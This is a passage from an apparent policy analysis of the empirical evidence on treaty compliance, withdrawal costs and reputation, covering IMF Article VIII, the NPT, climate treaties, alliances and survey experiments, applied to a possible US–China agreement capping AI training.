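Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that evidence of screening doesn't show that a treaty fails to constrain, because it can do both. A government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, but it can't foresee every crisis. If exports collapse three years later, it may want restrictions after all, and its promise could then hold it back. Simmons and Hopkins also counted reforms made before signing as evidence of the treaty's influence, because a government worried about looking inconsistent would want to be sure it could comply before promising to.

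Simmons and Hopkins also had technical objections. To separate the treaty's effect from that of hidden factors, a selection model needs a variable that affects signing but affects restrictions only through signing. They saw no argument that any of von Stein's variables met this condition. Without such a variable, the result depends on an assumption about how the unobserved factors are statistically distributed. Von Stein had also included a variable marking every year after a country signed. Because this variable identifies signatories perfectly, a model of this type has no finite best estimate. Simmons and Hopkins found that the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999 per cent.

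Their most revealing test was to rerun von Stein's model without its correction for hidden factors, changing nothing else. If selection explained the gap between 13 and 27 points, the estimate should have risen most of the way to 27. For countries one year past their last restriction, it rose only from 12.9 to 16.4. Most of the gap came from more routine modelling choices, mainly how each model accounted for the time since a country last had restrictions. Simmons had used smooth curves, while von Stein had used separate indicators for the first years. With von Stein's indicators, Simmons's original model would have given about 12 points even without a correction for hidden selection.

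This finding suggests that selection on hidden factors had less effect than von Stein thought, but it also means that the 27-point estimate depended heavily on a choice about which reasonable researchers disagree.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares each signatory with a very similar country that did not sign. They divided the data into six-year windows and picked the 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year. They then searched 1,634 windows without a signature for matches with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture some of the political will that von Stein had treated as unmeasurable, they also used related policies as signs of it, such as whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital or joined the GATT. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 windows, depending on how they filled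 gaps in the data. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

| Method | Estimated fall in the probability of restrictions | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with measured controls (Simmons, 2000) | Up to 27 points | No unmeasured factor drives both signing and restrictions, and smooth curves capture the effect of time |
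| The same regression with time markers | About 12 points | No unmeasured factor drives both, and the markers capture the effect of time |
| Selection model (von Stein) | 13 points in the first year, then almost none | Hidden factors follow the assumed distribution, and some variable affects signing alone |
| Matching (Simmons and Hopkins) | 24 points, with an interval from 4 to 43 | Matched countries do not differ in any important unmeasured way |

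The interval around the matching estimate includes von Stein's 13 points, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. Matching also left out about a third of the signatories, and those that remained were unusual. In one of the matched samples, 66 per cent of the future signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed. The IMF generally did not let a country accept Article VIII while it restricted payments, so these countries had to change their policies to join. Part of the 24 points may therefore reflect changes made to qualify, which are a real effect of the treaty but little evidence of whether fear for its reputation restrains a state later on.

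The statistics can't settle whether reforms made before signature count as an effect of the treaty, because that depends on what governments were thinking at the time. They also can't rule out a hidden factor that none of the proxies picked up. A later review, *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), called the methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect", citing both sides of the Article VIII dispute.

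### Treaties that seem to affect everything

A placebo test is one way to find out how often such methods show an effect that isn't there. If a drug trial shows a sugar pill curing patients, something is wrong with the trial's design. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, by Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, defines the social-science version as a tool for judging whether the assumptions behind a research design are plausible.

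*Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) used membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), or of its predecessor, the GATT, as a placebo. The researchers collected 16 published studies, containing 94 statistical models, of outcomes with little or no theoretical connection to trade rules, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They reran each model unchanged except for an added membership variable. Chance alone should have produced nine or ten significant results at the threshold used. Membership was statistically significant in 32 of the models (34 per cent), and 25 of the results passed a threshold ten times as strict.

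Some of these effects were large enough to be newsworthy. Membership appeared to reduce government torture by 4.3 per cent and lengthen life expectancy by about 2 per cent. Because trade could conceivably have such effects, Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the test with the Convention on Trade in Endangered Species, which requires licences for trade in certain plants and animals. They found a similarly high rate of false positives. Joining the convention appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 per cent and the probability of political instability by 43 per cent.

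The usual corrections did not reduce the error rate. Some hidden influences are fixed features of a country, some affect every country in the same year, and others, such as a change of government, affect one country at one time. Correcting for one of these can worsen the bias from another, and some corrections created new false positives. Slow trends also make errors more likely. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that two series can appear related by coincidence or because something else drives both, and that researchers may wrongly conclude that a law had an effect when each year's figures closely resemble the last. For example, treaty membership grew over the same decades in which people in much of the world became healthier and better educated.

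The 34 per cent is only a rough estimate of the error rate in research on treaties, because the 94 models come from only 16 studies and many of them share data. Chaudoin and colleagues suspect the true rate is higher in studies of ratification, where selection is likely to be more severe. They recommend asking how strong hidden selection would have to be, relative to the selection researchers can measure, to explain a result away. A finding that would disappear under slight hidden selection deserves little weight. To use this test, researchers need good prior knowledge of which measured factors matter.

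In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), the political scientist Yonatan Lupu tried to estimate the hidden factors by inferring states' preferences from the treaties they had joined, much as one can infer a legislator's politics from a voting record. He then compared states with similar preferences that had and had not joined particular human rights treaties. He found that the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but found no significant effect for the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights. His method improves on treating political will as unknowable, but it assumes that a state's general attitude to treaties is a good guide to its attitude to the one being studied. A government might sign dozens of environmental agreements while resisting limits on its military technology.

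### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most of this evidence concerns subjects far from military rivalry. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a closer parallel to AI, because it covers a dangerous technology that could give states an advantage. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. A state with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by joining, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. After accounting for states' prior preferences about treaties, Fuhrmann and Lupu still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their study is among the better statistical evidence that a security treaty can constrain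 its members.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* draws on Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies, whose results vary, and examines whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. There are good reasons to doubt that they can. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so a few cases can swing the result. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, leaving few outsiders for comparison, and the most important ones, India, Pakistan and Israel, stayed out partly to keep the nuclear option. American security guarantees and pressure on allies also discouraged proliferation in the same period.

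Defenders of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty can point to its record. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea has withdrawn in 50 years, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This record is impressive, but it is open to the objection that Downs and colleagues raised, since most members never wanted the bomb. North Korea did want it, but its weapons don't count against the treaty's record because it announced its withdrawal three years before its first nuclear test.

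One explanation for the apparent success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it reduces states' uncertainty about what others are doing and so gives them more to lose by cheating. Members also gain access to civilian nuclear technology. If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, they measured the combined effect of a promise, inspections and access to that technology. Their result does not support the idea that an AI cap could achieve as much with a promise alone.

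### Enforcement and other design choices

A comparison of environmental treaties gives some idea of which parts of such a package matter. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* examines the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the Kigali Amendment, which restricts hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling. It compares each participating country's emissions after the treaty with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of non-participants whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty.

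Kyoto and Paris had no detectable effect on emissions. The states that took on commitments were mostly wealthy democracies that would probably have cut emissions anyway. Kigali sharply reduced emissions of the gases it covers, although its membership was similar to that of Paris. The same method detected this strong effect, so a weak test is a less likely explanation for the null results for the other treaties.

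The paper's explanation is based on how members can respond to cheating. If a country misses its Kyoto target, the others can retaliate only by emitting more themselves, which harms everyone. Kigali builds on the Montreal Protocol for the ozone layer, which lets members withhold particular benefits from a state that cheats. This difference in design is a plausible cause, but the treaties also differ in scope. Kigali covers one family of industrial chemicals, whereas Kyoto and Paris concern fuels used throughout whole economies. Countries may have complied with Kigali partly because it cost them less.

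The climate failures are also a less direct warning for a bilateral AI agreement than for a global one. When 150 countries share a goal, any one of them can reasonably expect the agreement to survive if it cheats. In a bilateral agreement, both states know that cheating by either one could end it. The threat of collapse therefore deters cheating more strongly, as long as the other state finds out in time.

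The broadest evidence on design comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 that met a higher standard. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the findings. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian matters, the environment and the sea had no measurable effect overall. Studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child even linked it to more child labour, possibly because repressive governments gain diplomatic credit for signing and face few consequences afterwards.

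Outside trade and finance, the review found that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice under negotiators' control associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This is consistent with the compliance condition, which multiplies the probability of detection by what the cheater stands to lose, so that even certain detection deters nobody if the loss is zero. The result therefore gives little reason to think that inspections would fail in an AI agreement where detection led to a serious loss.

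The finding is suggestive, for several reasons. States choose which treaties carry penalties, and they may accept them most readily where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also add oversight to treaties on the hardest problems, where results would have been poor anyway, which would make oversight look less effective. To compare very different outcomes, the researchers converted each one into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a small effect in a large data set can score higher than a big effect in a small one. The review also excluded treaties between two countries, so it did not cover the bilateral nuclear agreements that serve as models for an AI deal.

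The placebo tests are another reason for caution, because a review that pools hundreds of studies can still inherit a bias that most of them share. Poirier and Hoffman report lower rates of child labour in countries that belonged to the GATT, one of the largest intended effects they find. This could be a real benefit of trade, but it closely resembles the effects that Chaudoin and colleagues found when they added GATT membership to studies of torture and life expectancy.

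The review also found that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because a large group must weaken the terms until everyone can accept them. Estimated effects were also larger when studies measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty changes how governments behave. But governments may also sign when they are already changing course, as the IMF data showed for many countries.

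### What a signature reveals

In her review, Simmons separates the burdens a government takes on to join an agreement from the consequences it faces for breaking it. The burdens of joining screen out insincere governments, while the consequences of a breach can constrain sincere and insincere ones alike. One common burden of joining is ratification. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and Simmons cites work by the political scientist Lisa Martin showing that presidents tend to choose treaties over simpler executive agreements for the deals they value most.

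A short calculation shows why the cost of joining matters so much when trust is low. Let t again be the chance, as Washington sees it, that Beijing would keep an AI agreement. Let a be the probability that a government which would comply agrees to join, and b the probability that a government which would cheat does so. Once Beijing has joined, Washington's estimate should become

ta/(ta + (1 − t)b).

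If the terms demand nothing, both sorts of government join, so a equals b and the estimate stays at t. If the terms are demanding enough to put off most cheats and a few honest governments, so that a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, an initial estimate of 20 per cent rises to 50 per cent. This is above the one-third threshold at which signing becomes worthwhile when R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Beijing can apply the same reasoning to Washington.

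The AI understandings of 2026 required so little that the two governments gave up almost nothing by joining, so each government's acceptance gives the other almost no evidence about whether it would keep a cap.

The IMF's practice suggests a more informative sequence, in which a state changes its conduct before it gets member status. For a cap on training, each government might have to declare its largest data centres and let the other side check the declaration before the limits took effect. This requirement would screen governments well because all of them would give up some secrecy, but one planning a hidden training run would also make that run harder to carry out. A large fee would screen them poorly, since a state that expected to win a technological race by cheating would gladly pay it.

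Even a demanding entry test shows only what a government intends when it joins. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII had little constraining power once the conditions that led a country to sign had changed. In AI, an election or a technical advance that raised the value of cheating could change those conditions quickly. A government that had joined in good faith would then reconsider the agreement, and its decision would depend on what it was likely to lose by breaching or leaving it.

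## Statistical studies of what a broken commitment costs

A state that breaks or leaves an agreement may lose cooperation from its partners, from other governments that hear about it, or from neither. Researchers have tried to measure this loss from records of treaty withdrawals, broken alliances and unpaid debts. Most find some loss, but they disagree about how large it is and whether anyone other than the former partners cooperates less.

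### What happens after a state leaves a treaty

The broadest evidence concerns withdrawal from treaties. *Damaged Relations* (2023), by the political scientist Averell Schmidt, uses the United Nations treaty register's records of ratifications and withdrawals for 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. In 572 of the withdrawals, one state left while others remained bound. One exit often prompts more, and members who expect another may change their behaviour beforehand, so the main analysis uses only the 222 exits that came first.

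Schmidt measured each state's cooperation with the leaver by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties the state ratified each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so its score towards the United States that year was four. Because the leaver is already in these treaties, a fall in the score reflects other states' decisions.

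The study compares members of the abandoned treaty with non-members, before and after the exit. Suppose members averaged 1.5 such ratifications before the exit and 0.5 after it, while non-members went from 1 to 0.5. The members' average fell by 1, but the non-members' average also fell by 0.5, so half of the members' fall probably had some other cause. The estimated effect of the exit is the remaining 0.5. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount if nobody had left. To make that more plausible, Schmidt matched each member with non-members that had cooperated with the leaver to a similar degree over the previous four years and had similar levels of trade, power and democracy.

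In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with it, relative to non-members. Schmidt gives this figure in both the working paper and the published article. In the working paper, the drop ranges from 5.3 per cent after one year to 9.8 per cent after four. The average treaty had about 25 members, which together would otherwise have made about 368 such ratifications in seven years, so the effect amounts to about 29 fewer. Schmidt found no significant change in non-members' behaviour.

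### Damaged relations or a bad reputation

Three explanations of how withdrawal relates to later cooperation make different predictions.

| Explanation | Members of the abandoned treaty | Non-members | When cooperation falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit is a by-product of changed interests or power | Cooperate less | No clear prediction | Before the exit |
| The exit gives the state a general reputation for unreliability | Cooperate less | Cooperate less | After the exit |
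| The exit damages relations with the partners left behind | Cooperate less | Little change | After the exit |
| Schmidt's result | Cooperated less | No significant change | After the exit |

Withdrawals are public, so if governments were only revising their estimate of the leaver's reliability, members and non-members should both have become more cautious. Schmidt's explanation is that members experience the exit differently because it harms them, they have to defend the treaty in public, and they feel that a partner has let them down.

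Schmidt found a larger effect for treaties with at least 20 members. This is evidence against one reply that a defender of the reputation theory could make, that non-members did not notice the withdrawals. If they had not noticed, the gap between members and non-members should be widest for small, obscure treaties. The effect was also larger when a major power left, so strong states do not seem to be exempt from it.

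Schmidt tested the by-product explanation by repeating the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier. Cooperation did not fall significantly in those years, so a slow drift apart is less likely to be the cause. The test can't rule out a sudden change, such as a new government that leaves a treaty and quarrels with the same partners about other things.

Schmidt's case study of France illustrates the difficulty. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's status of forces agreement, and President Charles de Gaulle told American troops to leave. President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials to avoid recriminations, but they were angry anyway. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked de Gaulle whether the order included "the dead Americans in military cemeteries". Senior American and West German officials then sought larger concessions from France. Outside the alliance, Japanese officials seem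 to have said almost nothing in public, and the Soviet ambassador offered France a treaty. NATO members began to ratify fewer agreements with France than non-members did. This fits the theory of damaged relations, but the exit was not the only source of friction, because de Gaulle was also at odds with several of these governments over Britain's entry into the European Economic Community.

The damage could also spread to other subjects. Exits from economic and security treaties, which tend to harm the remaining members directly, also reduced members' cooperation on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties reduced cooperation within those fields but had a much weaker effect on economic and security agreements, and some of that decline seems to have begun before the exit. This fits Downs and Jones's expectation that breaches in trade and security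 do the widest damage. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones, so there is little evidence on security. The effects on other subjects also became weaker when Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both groups.

A state that left a bilateral AI agreement would leave only one partner behind. If Schmidt's findings apply, F would consist mostly of what the United States and China could withhold from each other, such as trade or military contacts, and other countries would add little. This is an extrapolation, because Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties, whose records seldom show which side ended them. The measure of cooperation is also undemanding, since joining a convention with dozens of members requires little trust in any one of them. A government might be far more reluctant to sign a two-party security agreement with a state that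 had recently left one.

### The cost of leaving an organisation

Research on international organisations finds more reaction from outsiders. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a book chapter by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), reports that analysts see more political risk in a country that has left an organisation and that investors have less confidence in it. Such a country is also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with it. The whole General Assembly elects the temporary members, so this penalty doesn't come only from former partners. Withdrawal may not be the cause of all these differences, since a government in political trouble could both leave organisations and frighten investors.

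The same chapter finds that states leaving economic organisations suffer only limited material losses on average, partly because they can often find a substitute. In an earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research showing that states which leave investment treaties keep most of their legal protections because other treaties overlap. They also cite a study by Zorzeta Bakaki and Tobias Böhmelt in which countries that left economic organisations were less likely to make a bilateral trade agreement the following year. A cap on AI training would probably have no overlapping treaty, so a state that left would lose all of the cap's benefits. That loss is the R − P term of the compliance condition, though, and adds nothing to F.

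The number of agreements a state has left is a poor measure of its reliability. Bang-Jensen's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are among the states most invested in cooperation, were also among the most prone to leaving, even as a share of the treaties they had joined. Bang-Jensen distinguishes principled exits, in which a state rejects a treaty's values, from pragmatic ones, in which it leaves to avoid the consequences of a violation. Several states with strong women's rights, for instance, made principled exits from old labour conventions that restricted women's work, while Burundi's departure from the International Criminal Court was pragmatic. A government considering an AI agreement has more to fear from a partner with a record of pragmatic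 exits.

The American withdrawals of January 2026 are hard to compare with the exits studied in this research. Only six of the 66 bodies on the withdrawal list are formal intergovernmental organisations of the kind that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas study, according to their article in Good Authority (2026), a political science site. But the United States had left only 18 such organisations in its history, and never more than two in one year. Estimates based on isolated exits may not show how governments respond to a series of them.

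### Broken alliances and unpaid debts

A state that secretly exceeded a training cap would be violating an agreement rather than leaving it. Studies of military alliances are closer to that case because they include outright violations.

Earlier tests of reputation mostly examined military crises, where selection makes the results hard to interpret. A state with a reputation for firmness may never face a challenge, and so never appear in the data. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances instead and found that states that had honoured their past alliances were more likely to form new ones. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, objected that his models did not consider how power and democracy change the effect of a violation. An unreliable ally may still be worth having if it has a strong army, while a weak state with the same record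 has little to offer.

*Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues, 2012) reached a similar result with data from 1816 to 2000. In its model, old violations matter less as time passes, and a government also learns from how a potential ally has treated states similar to its own. Schmidt did not find this kind of second-hand learning among non-members. The two results may be compatible, because an ally's desertion in wartime is evidence of the risk its next partner would run, while a state's exit from a customs convention reveals little to countries that never belonged to it.

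A violation is strong evidence that a state is unreliable only if reliable states would have been much less likely to commit it. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) makes this point about alliances. Suppose a government thinks a possible partner has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. If reliable states break an alliance 5 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 40 per cent, a single violation cuts that estimate to 11 per cent. If a severe crisis would have led 35 per cent of reliable states to break the alliance, and still 40 per cent of unreliable ones, the estimate falls only to 47 per cent. American officials who blame the pandemic for China's shortfall under the "Phase One" trade deal should therefore lower their estimate of China's reliability much less than officials who think China never meant to buy the goods.

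*Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), by the political scientist Michael Tomz, examines three centuries of lending to governments. Investors charged untested borrowers higher interest rates and lowered them as the borrowers built up a record of repayment. They treated a government that defaulted in good times more harshly than one that defaulted in a depression. Tomz found little sign that creditors used gunboats or trade sanctions to make governments pay, so fear of losing access to credit was probably a major reason governments repaid.

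Reputation works unusually well in debt markets. Everyone can see a missed payment, lenders can charge for a small increase in risk, and a government that borrows regularly will soon need to borrow again. But a violation of an AI cap could stay hidden for months, and the victim could not respond by raising an interest rate.

### The case against reputation

The best-known sceptics studied reputations for resolve, the willingness to fight or stand firm. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to argue that people explain unwelcome behaviour by a person's character and welcome behaviour by the situation. Leaders welcome an adversary backing down, so they attribute it to the pressure the adversary was under and expect it to stand firm next time. Adversaries would therefore rarely get a reputation for weakness, and allies would rarely get one for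 loyalty. Mercer tested this on the diplomatic crises before the First World War.

In *Calculating Credibility*, Daryl Press examined how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the 1930s and during the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that they looked at an opponent's current power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied that records of crises are the wrong evidence to use, because past conduct affects whom a state decides to challenge. Once a crisis has begun, both sides already know each other's records, so their discussions turn to troops and interests. In data on many international disputes, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. This doesn't show what any leader was thinking, but it is hard to explain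 if past behaviour is irrelevant.

A government that never gives way in a crisis might still cheat on every arms treaty it signs, so Press's cases, which concern resolve rather than reliability, are only indirect evidence about AI agreements. His argument still carries over easily enough. Chinese officials might judge an American promise on AI by what Washington would gain from breaking it now, and give little weight to the Iran nuclear deal. Mercer's theory is more awkward for negotiators, because if Beijing explains American violations by character and American compliance by circumstances, years of good behaviour would do little to build trust.

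### Whose reputation is it?

Researchers have mostly relied on assumption to decide whether a record of broken commitments belongs to a leader or a state. Gibler gave a bad record to the leader who violated an alliance, so it disappeared when that leader left office. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), attach the record to the state. They argue that alliances usually outlast the leaders who sign them, that many leaders leave office before they can build a reputation, and that part of a country's reliability comes from its voters and institutions. These are reasonable arguments for coding the data that way, but they don't test whether the record belongs to the state.

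Schmidt found that the effect of an exit varied little whether or not the country that left later changed its leader. In France's case, however, NATO members' cooperation with it recovered to its earlier level by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. Schmidt treats this recovery as an anomaly, but it may also be a sign that partners forgive a country more readily when they can blame one dominant leader.

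Governments could have a practical reason to blame a broken commitment on the leader rather than the state. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued in *Punishing the Prince* (2008) that if other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheats but resume cooperation with the successor, citizens have a reason to replace the cheater. This threat is strongest against leaders whom citizens can easily remove. It would constrain an American president more than a Chinese one, unless the American president was about to leave office anyway.

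When successive leaders keep reversing each other's decisions, the state itself can get a reputation for it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) recount in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* how the United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under President Reagan and returned under George W. Bush. It left again during Trump's first term, returned under Biden and is due to leave a third time on 31 December 2026. About half of all states that leave an organisation eventually return. A partner that has watched the United States leave and rejoin UNESCO would have little reason to treat either an American exit or return as permanent.

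### Harder terms instead of a refusal

Unreliable states still find partners. If a bad record changes the terms of agreements more often than it prevents them, studies that count agreements will understate how much it harms the state.

*Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (Mattes 2012) examined bilateral alliances formed between 1919 and 2001. Mattes expected states to demand three burdensome safeguards from a partner with a history of violations: more precise wording about when the obligation to help applies, links to other issues, and more developed joint institutions. Each makes the promise harder to evade or more damaging to break. She expected these safeguards mainly in alliances between states of similar power, because a major power may not depend enough on a weak ally to insist on them, and a weak state can't force a strong one to accept them. The results generally supported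 both expectations.

The United States and China are close enough in power to resemble Mattes's symmetric pairs. Either could refuse a vague AI agreement, and each has reason to worry about the other's record. Her findings suggest that any agreement between them would have detailed terms. But her data cover only alliances that formed, so they can't show how many negotiations failed because one side found the safeguards too intrusive. That is a serious risk when the safeguard is access to a data centre. *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's dissertation on alliance design, also reports that South Koreans surveyed wanted less military integration with an unreliable ally, which is a further complication.

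States can also spread the risk across several partners. Narang and LeVeck compare a set of alliances to an investment portfolio, in which one bad asset matters less if the investor holds many others. They counted each state's past violations of bilateral alliances and tested whether a worse record led to different kinds of alliance up to 2001. Their data set has 71 violations between 1919 and 1989. These include cases in which a state unilaterally declared an alliance over, some of which would count as withdrawals under a stricter definition.

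Each past violation made a state about 4 per cent more likely to enter a multilateral alliance instead of a bilateral one when it gained a new ally. This held after Narang and LeVeck controlled for power, democracy, recent conflicts and region. The effect is statistically clear but small, and adding the record of violations improved the model's fit by only one percentage point. Within multilateral alliances, unreliable members tended to be the militarily stronger ones, which fits with partners accepting more risk in return for more help. Members' records of violation were also less correlated than in bilateral alliances, so one shock was less likely to make all of them default.

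States with an unreliable bilateral ally also seemed to hedge by making more alliances. If the worst ally had one more violation on its record, the state had about 5 per cent more bilateral alliances. Narang and LeVeck caution that this may not be hedging, because a state with many allies is more likely to have at least one bad one.

Pooling would work badly for a cap on AI training. A defensive alliance can still fight if one member stays at home, but the restraint of a cap's other members does not make up for one that secretly trains a dangerous system, and more members mean more possible cheats. Hedging would work better. A government could comply with the cap while keeping the staff, chips and defences it would need if the other side cheated, which would raise S, its payoff when it complies and the other cheats. But the same preparations would also let it break out of the cap faster,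 which could alarm its partner.

### Costs that the records miss

States choose whether to leave, so researchers mostly observe cases in which states expected to lose little by leaving. Suppose that leaving would bring every state a benefit of 3, and losses that vary evenly between 0 and 10 across states. Only states with losses below 3 would leave, and their average loss would be 1.5, although the average for all states is 5. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give this strategic selection as one reason the material losses they observe are small. They also estimate that states carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave an organisation. Fear of the losses may partly explain this, but states also drop some threats because they succeed. In 2018, Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, and dropped the threat after winning lower costs.

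Schmidt's data have a related gap, because the UN register records formal withdrawals but not states that simply stop complying. In all but two of the 222 exits, the timing followed the treaty's own withdrawal clause. The 7.9 per cent therefore roughly measures the effect of leaving lawfully. Outsiders may see nothing wrong with a lawful exit but react strongly to a state caught cheating. The register also includes many exits from treaties of no political importance, which pulls the average down. Counts of ratifications also cannot measure the consequences that Blandford thinks most serious after a security breach, such as a rival's decision to arm.

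The estimates could also be too high if a sudden change of government caused both the exit and the loss of cooperation. The published figures are therefore not a safe minimum for F, even though selection probably makes them too low on balance.

No data set includes a violation that nobody discovered. The alliance studies describe what happens to states known to have broken their word, so they can help estimate F but not the probability q of being caught. They also count a state that cheats undetected as a reliable partner. Failing to help an ally in a war is hard to conceal, so this error is probably small for alliances. It could be much larger for limits on AI development, where a violation might be a training run inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

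## Survey experiments on publics and officials

Governments choose whether to sign, leave or cheat on agreements, and those choices bias comparisons drawn from treaty and alliance records. Survey experiments avoid this problem by describing a situation to a sample of people and varying one detail at random, such as whether a country has signed a treaty. The groups reading each version should be alike in other respects, so any clear difference in their answers is probably due to that detail.

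Respondents in survey experiments judge an invented decision moments after reading about the promise it breaks, and their answers have no consequences for them. The experiments can show that people care about broken commitments, but they are therefore weak evidence of how much a real government would suffer for breaking one.

Many of these experiments examine *audience costs*, the support that leaders lose at home when they go back on a commitment. The reputation loss F does not include this penalty, so it would be added to F in the compliance condition. Audience costs would also partly answer Brewster's objection about leaders who leave office early, because voters can punish the leader who broke the promise.

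### How a treaty changes expectations of others

Michael Tomz ran the first experiments on treaty commitments, in *Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs* (2008). Chilton and Tingley (2013), in *Why the Study of International Law Needs Experiments*, describe one in which people read randomly assigned arguments for and against breaking off trade with Burma. Those who read that breaking off trade would violate a treaty the United States had signed were 17 per cent more likely to oppose the policy.

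The other experiment is closer to an arms control problem. Members of the British Parliament read a description, in the style of an intelligence report, of a country that might be developing nuclear weapons. Only some versions listed the country as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MPs who read that it was a member thought it less likely to be building a bomb.

Chilton and Tingley go too far in treating this as an effect of international law itself, separate from whatever leads states to sign. Random assignment made the two groups of MPs alike, but the MPs could still have reasoned that countries which want a bomb tend not to sign. They may have thought that the treaty constrained its members, or only that its members were states that didn't want a bomb anyway.

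A treaty can also make people more willing to punish a foreign government that breaks its word. Tingley and Tomz told 708 Americans about a country that had increased its use of fossil fuels. Half read that the country had said it would not do so, and half read that it had promised not to in a treaty. Support for economic sanctions was 37 per cent in the first group and 51 per cent in the second. If the same holds for AI, a signed agreement would give a government more public support for a penalty than the separate statements that Washington and Beijing issued in 2026 would.

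Experiments can also test whether observers blame a country or its leader. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), argue that a reputation attaches more strongly to whoever has more influence over the decision. In two experiments, one about a conflict between the United States and Iran, they found large country-specific reputations. The experiments concerned resolve, so they don't show how anyone judged the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal. But if the theory also applies to reliability, the Chinese government would blame the president more for an exit that the president ordered alone than for one that Congress had demanded.

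### Officials who doubt their own country's word

A government may also doubt that its own country will keep an agreement, for example because the opposition has promised to leave it. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *No False Promises* (2017), studied how such doubt affects the decision to join. Their sample was 95 American policy elites with an average of 22 years' experience, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives.

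Each participant read about a trade agreement that would benefit its members more if others also complied. A random half read that an independent body would promptly punish violators by taking away some of the agreement's benefits, and the other half read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. Participants used a five-step scale, with each step covering about 20 percentage points, to rate how likely they were to sign. They then learned that their country had a 50 per cent chance of being unable to meet its obligations, and answered again.

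The average answer fell by 0.74 of a step, or about 15 percentage points. The fall was only about 3 points larger when the agreement had formal enforcement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that officials dislike making false promises even when no institution can punish them, and suggest that officials fear informal retaliation or damage to their country's reputation. More patient participants reacted more strongly, which fits this explanation because these harms take time to occur. But patience wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about the more patient participants could explain their reaction.

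The result is limited evidence against formal enforcement. The questionnaire prompted both groups to think about reputation by reminding them that failing to comply could damage the country's credibility. The sample was also small, and a rough calculation from the reported significance levels gives the 3-point difference a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −7 to +13. The questions were only about joining, so the experiment can't show whether enforcement would keep a member in compliance later.

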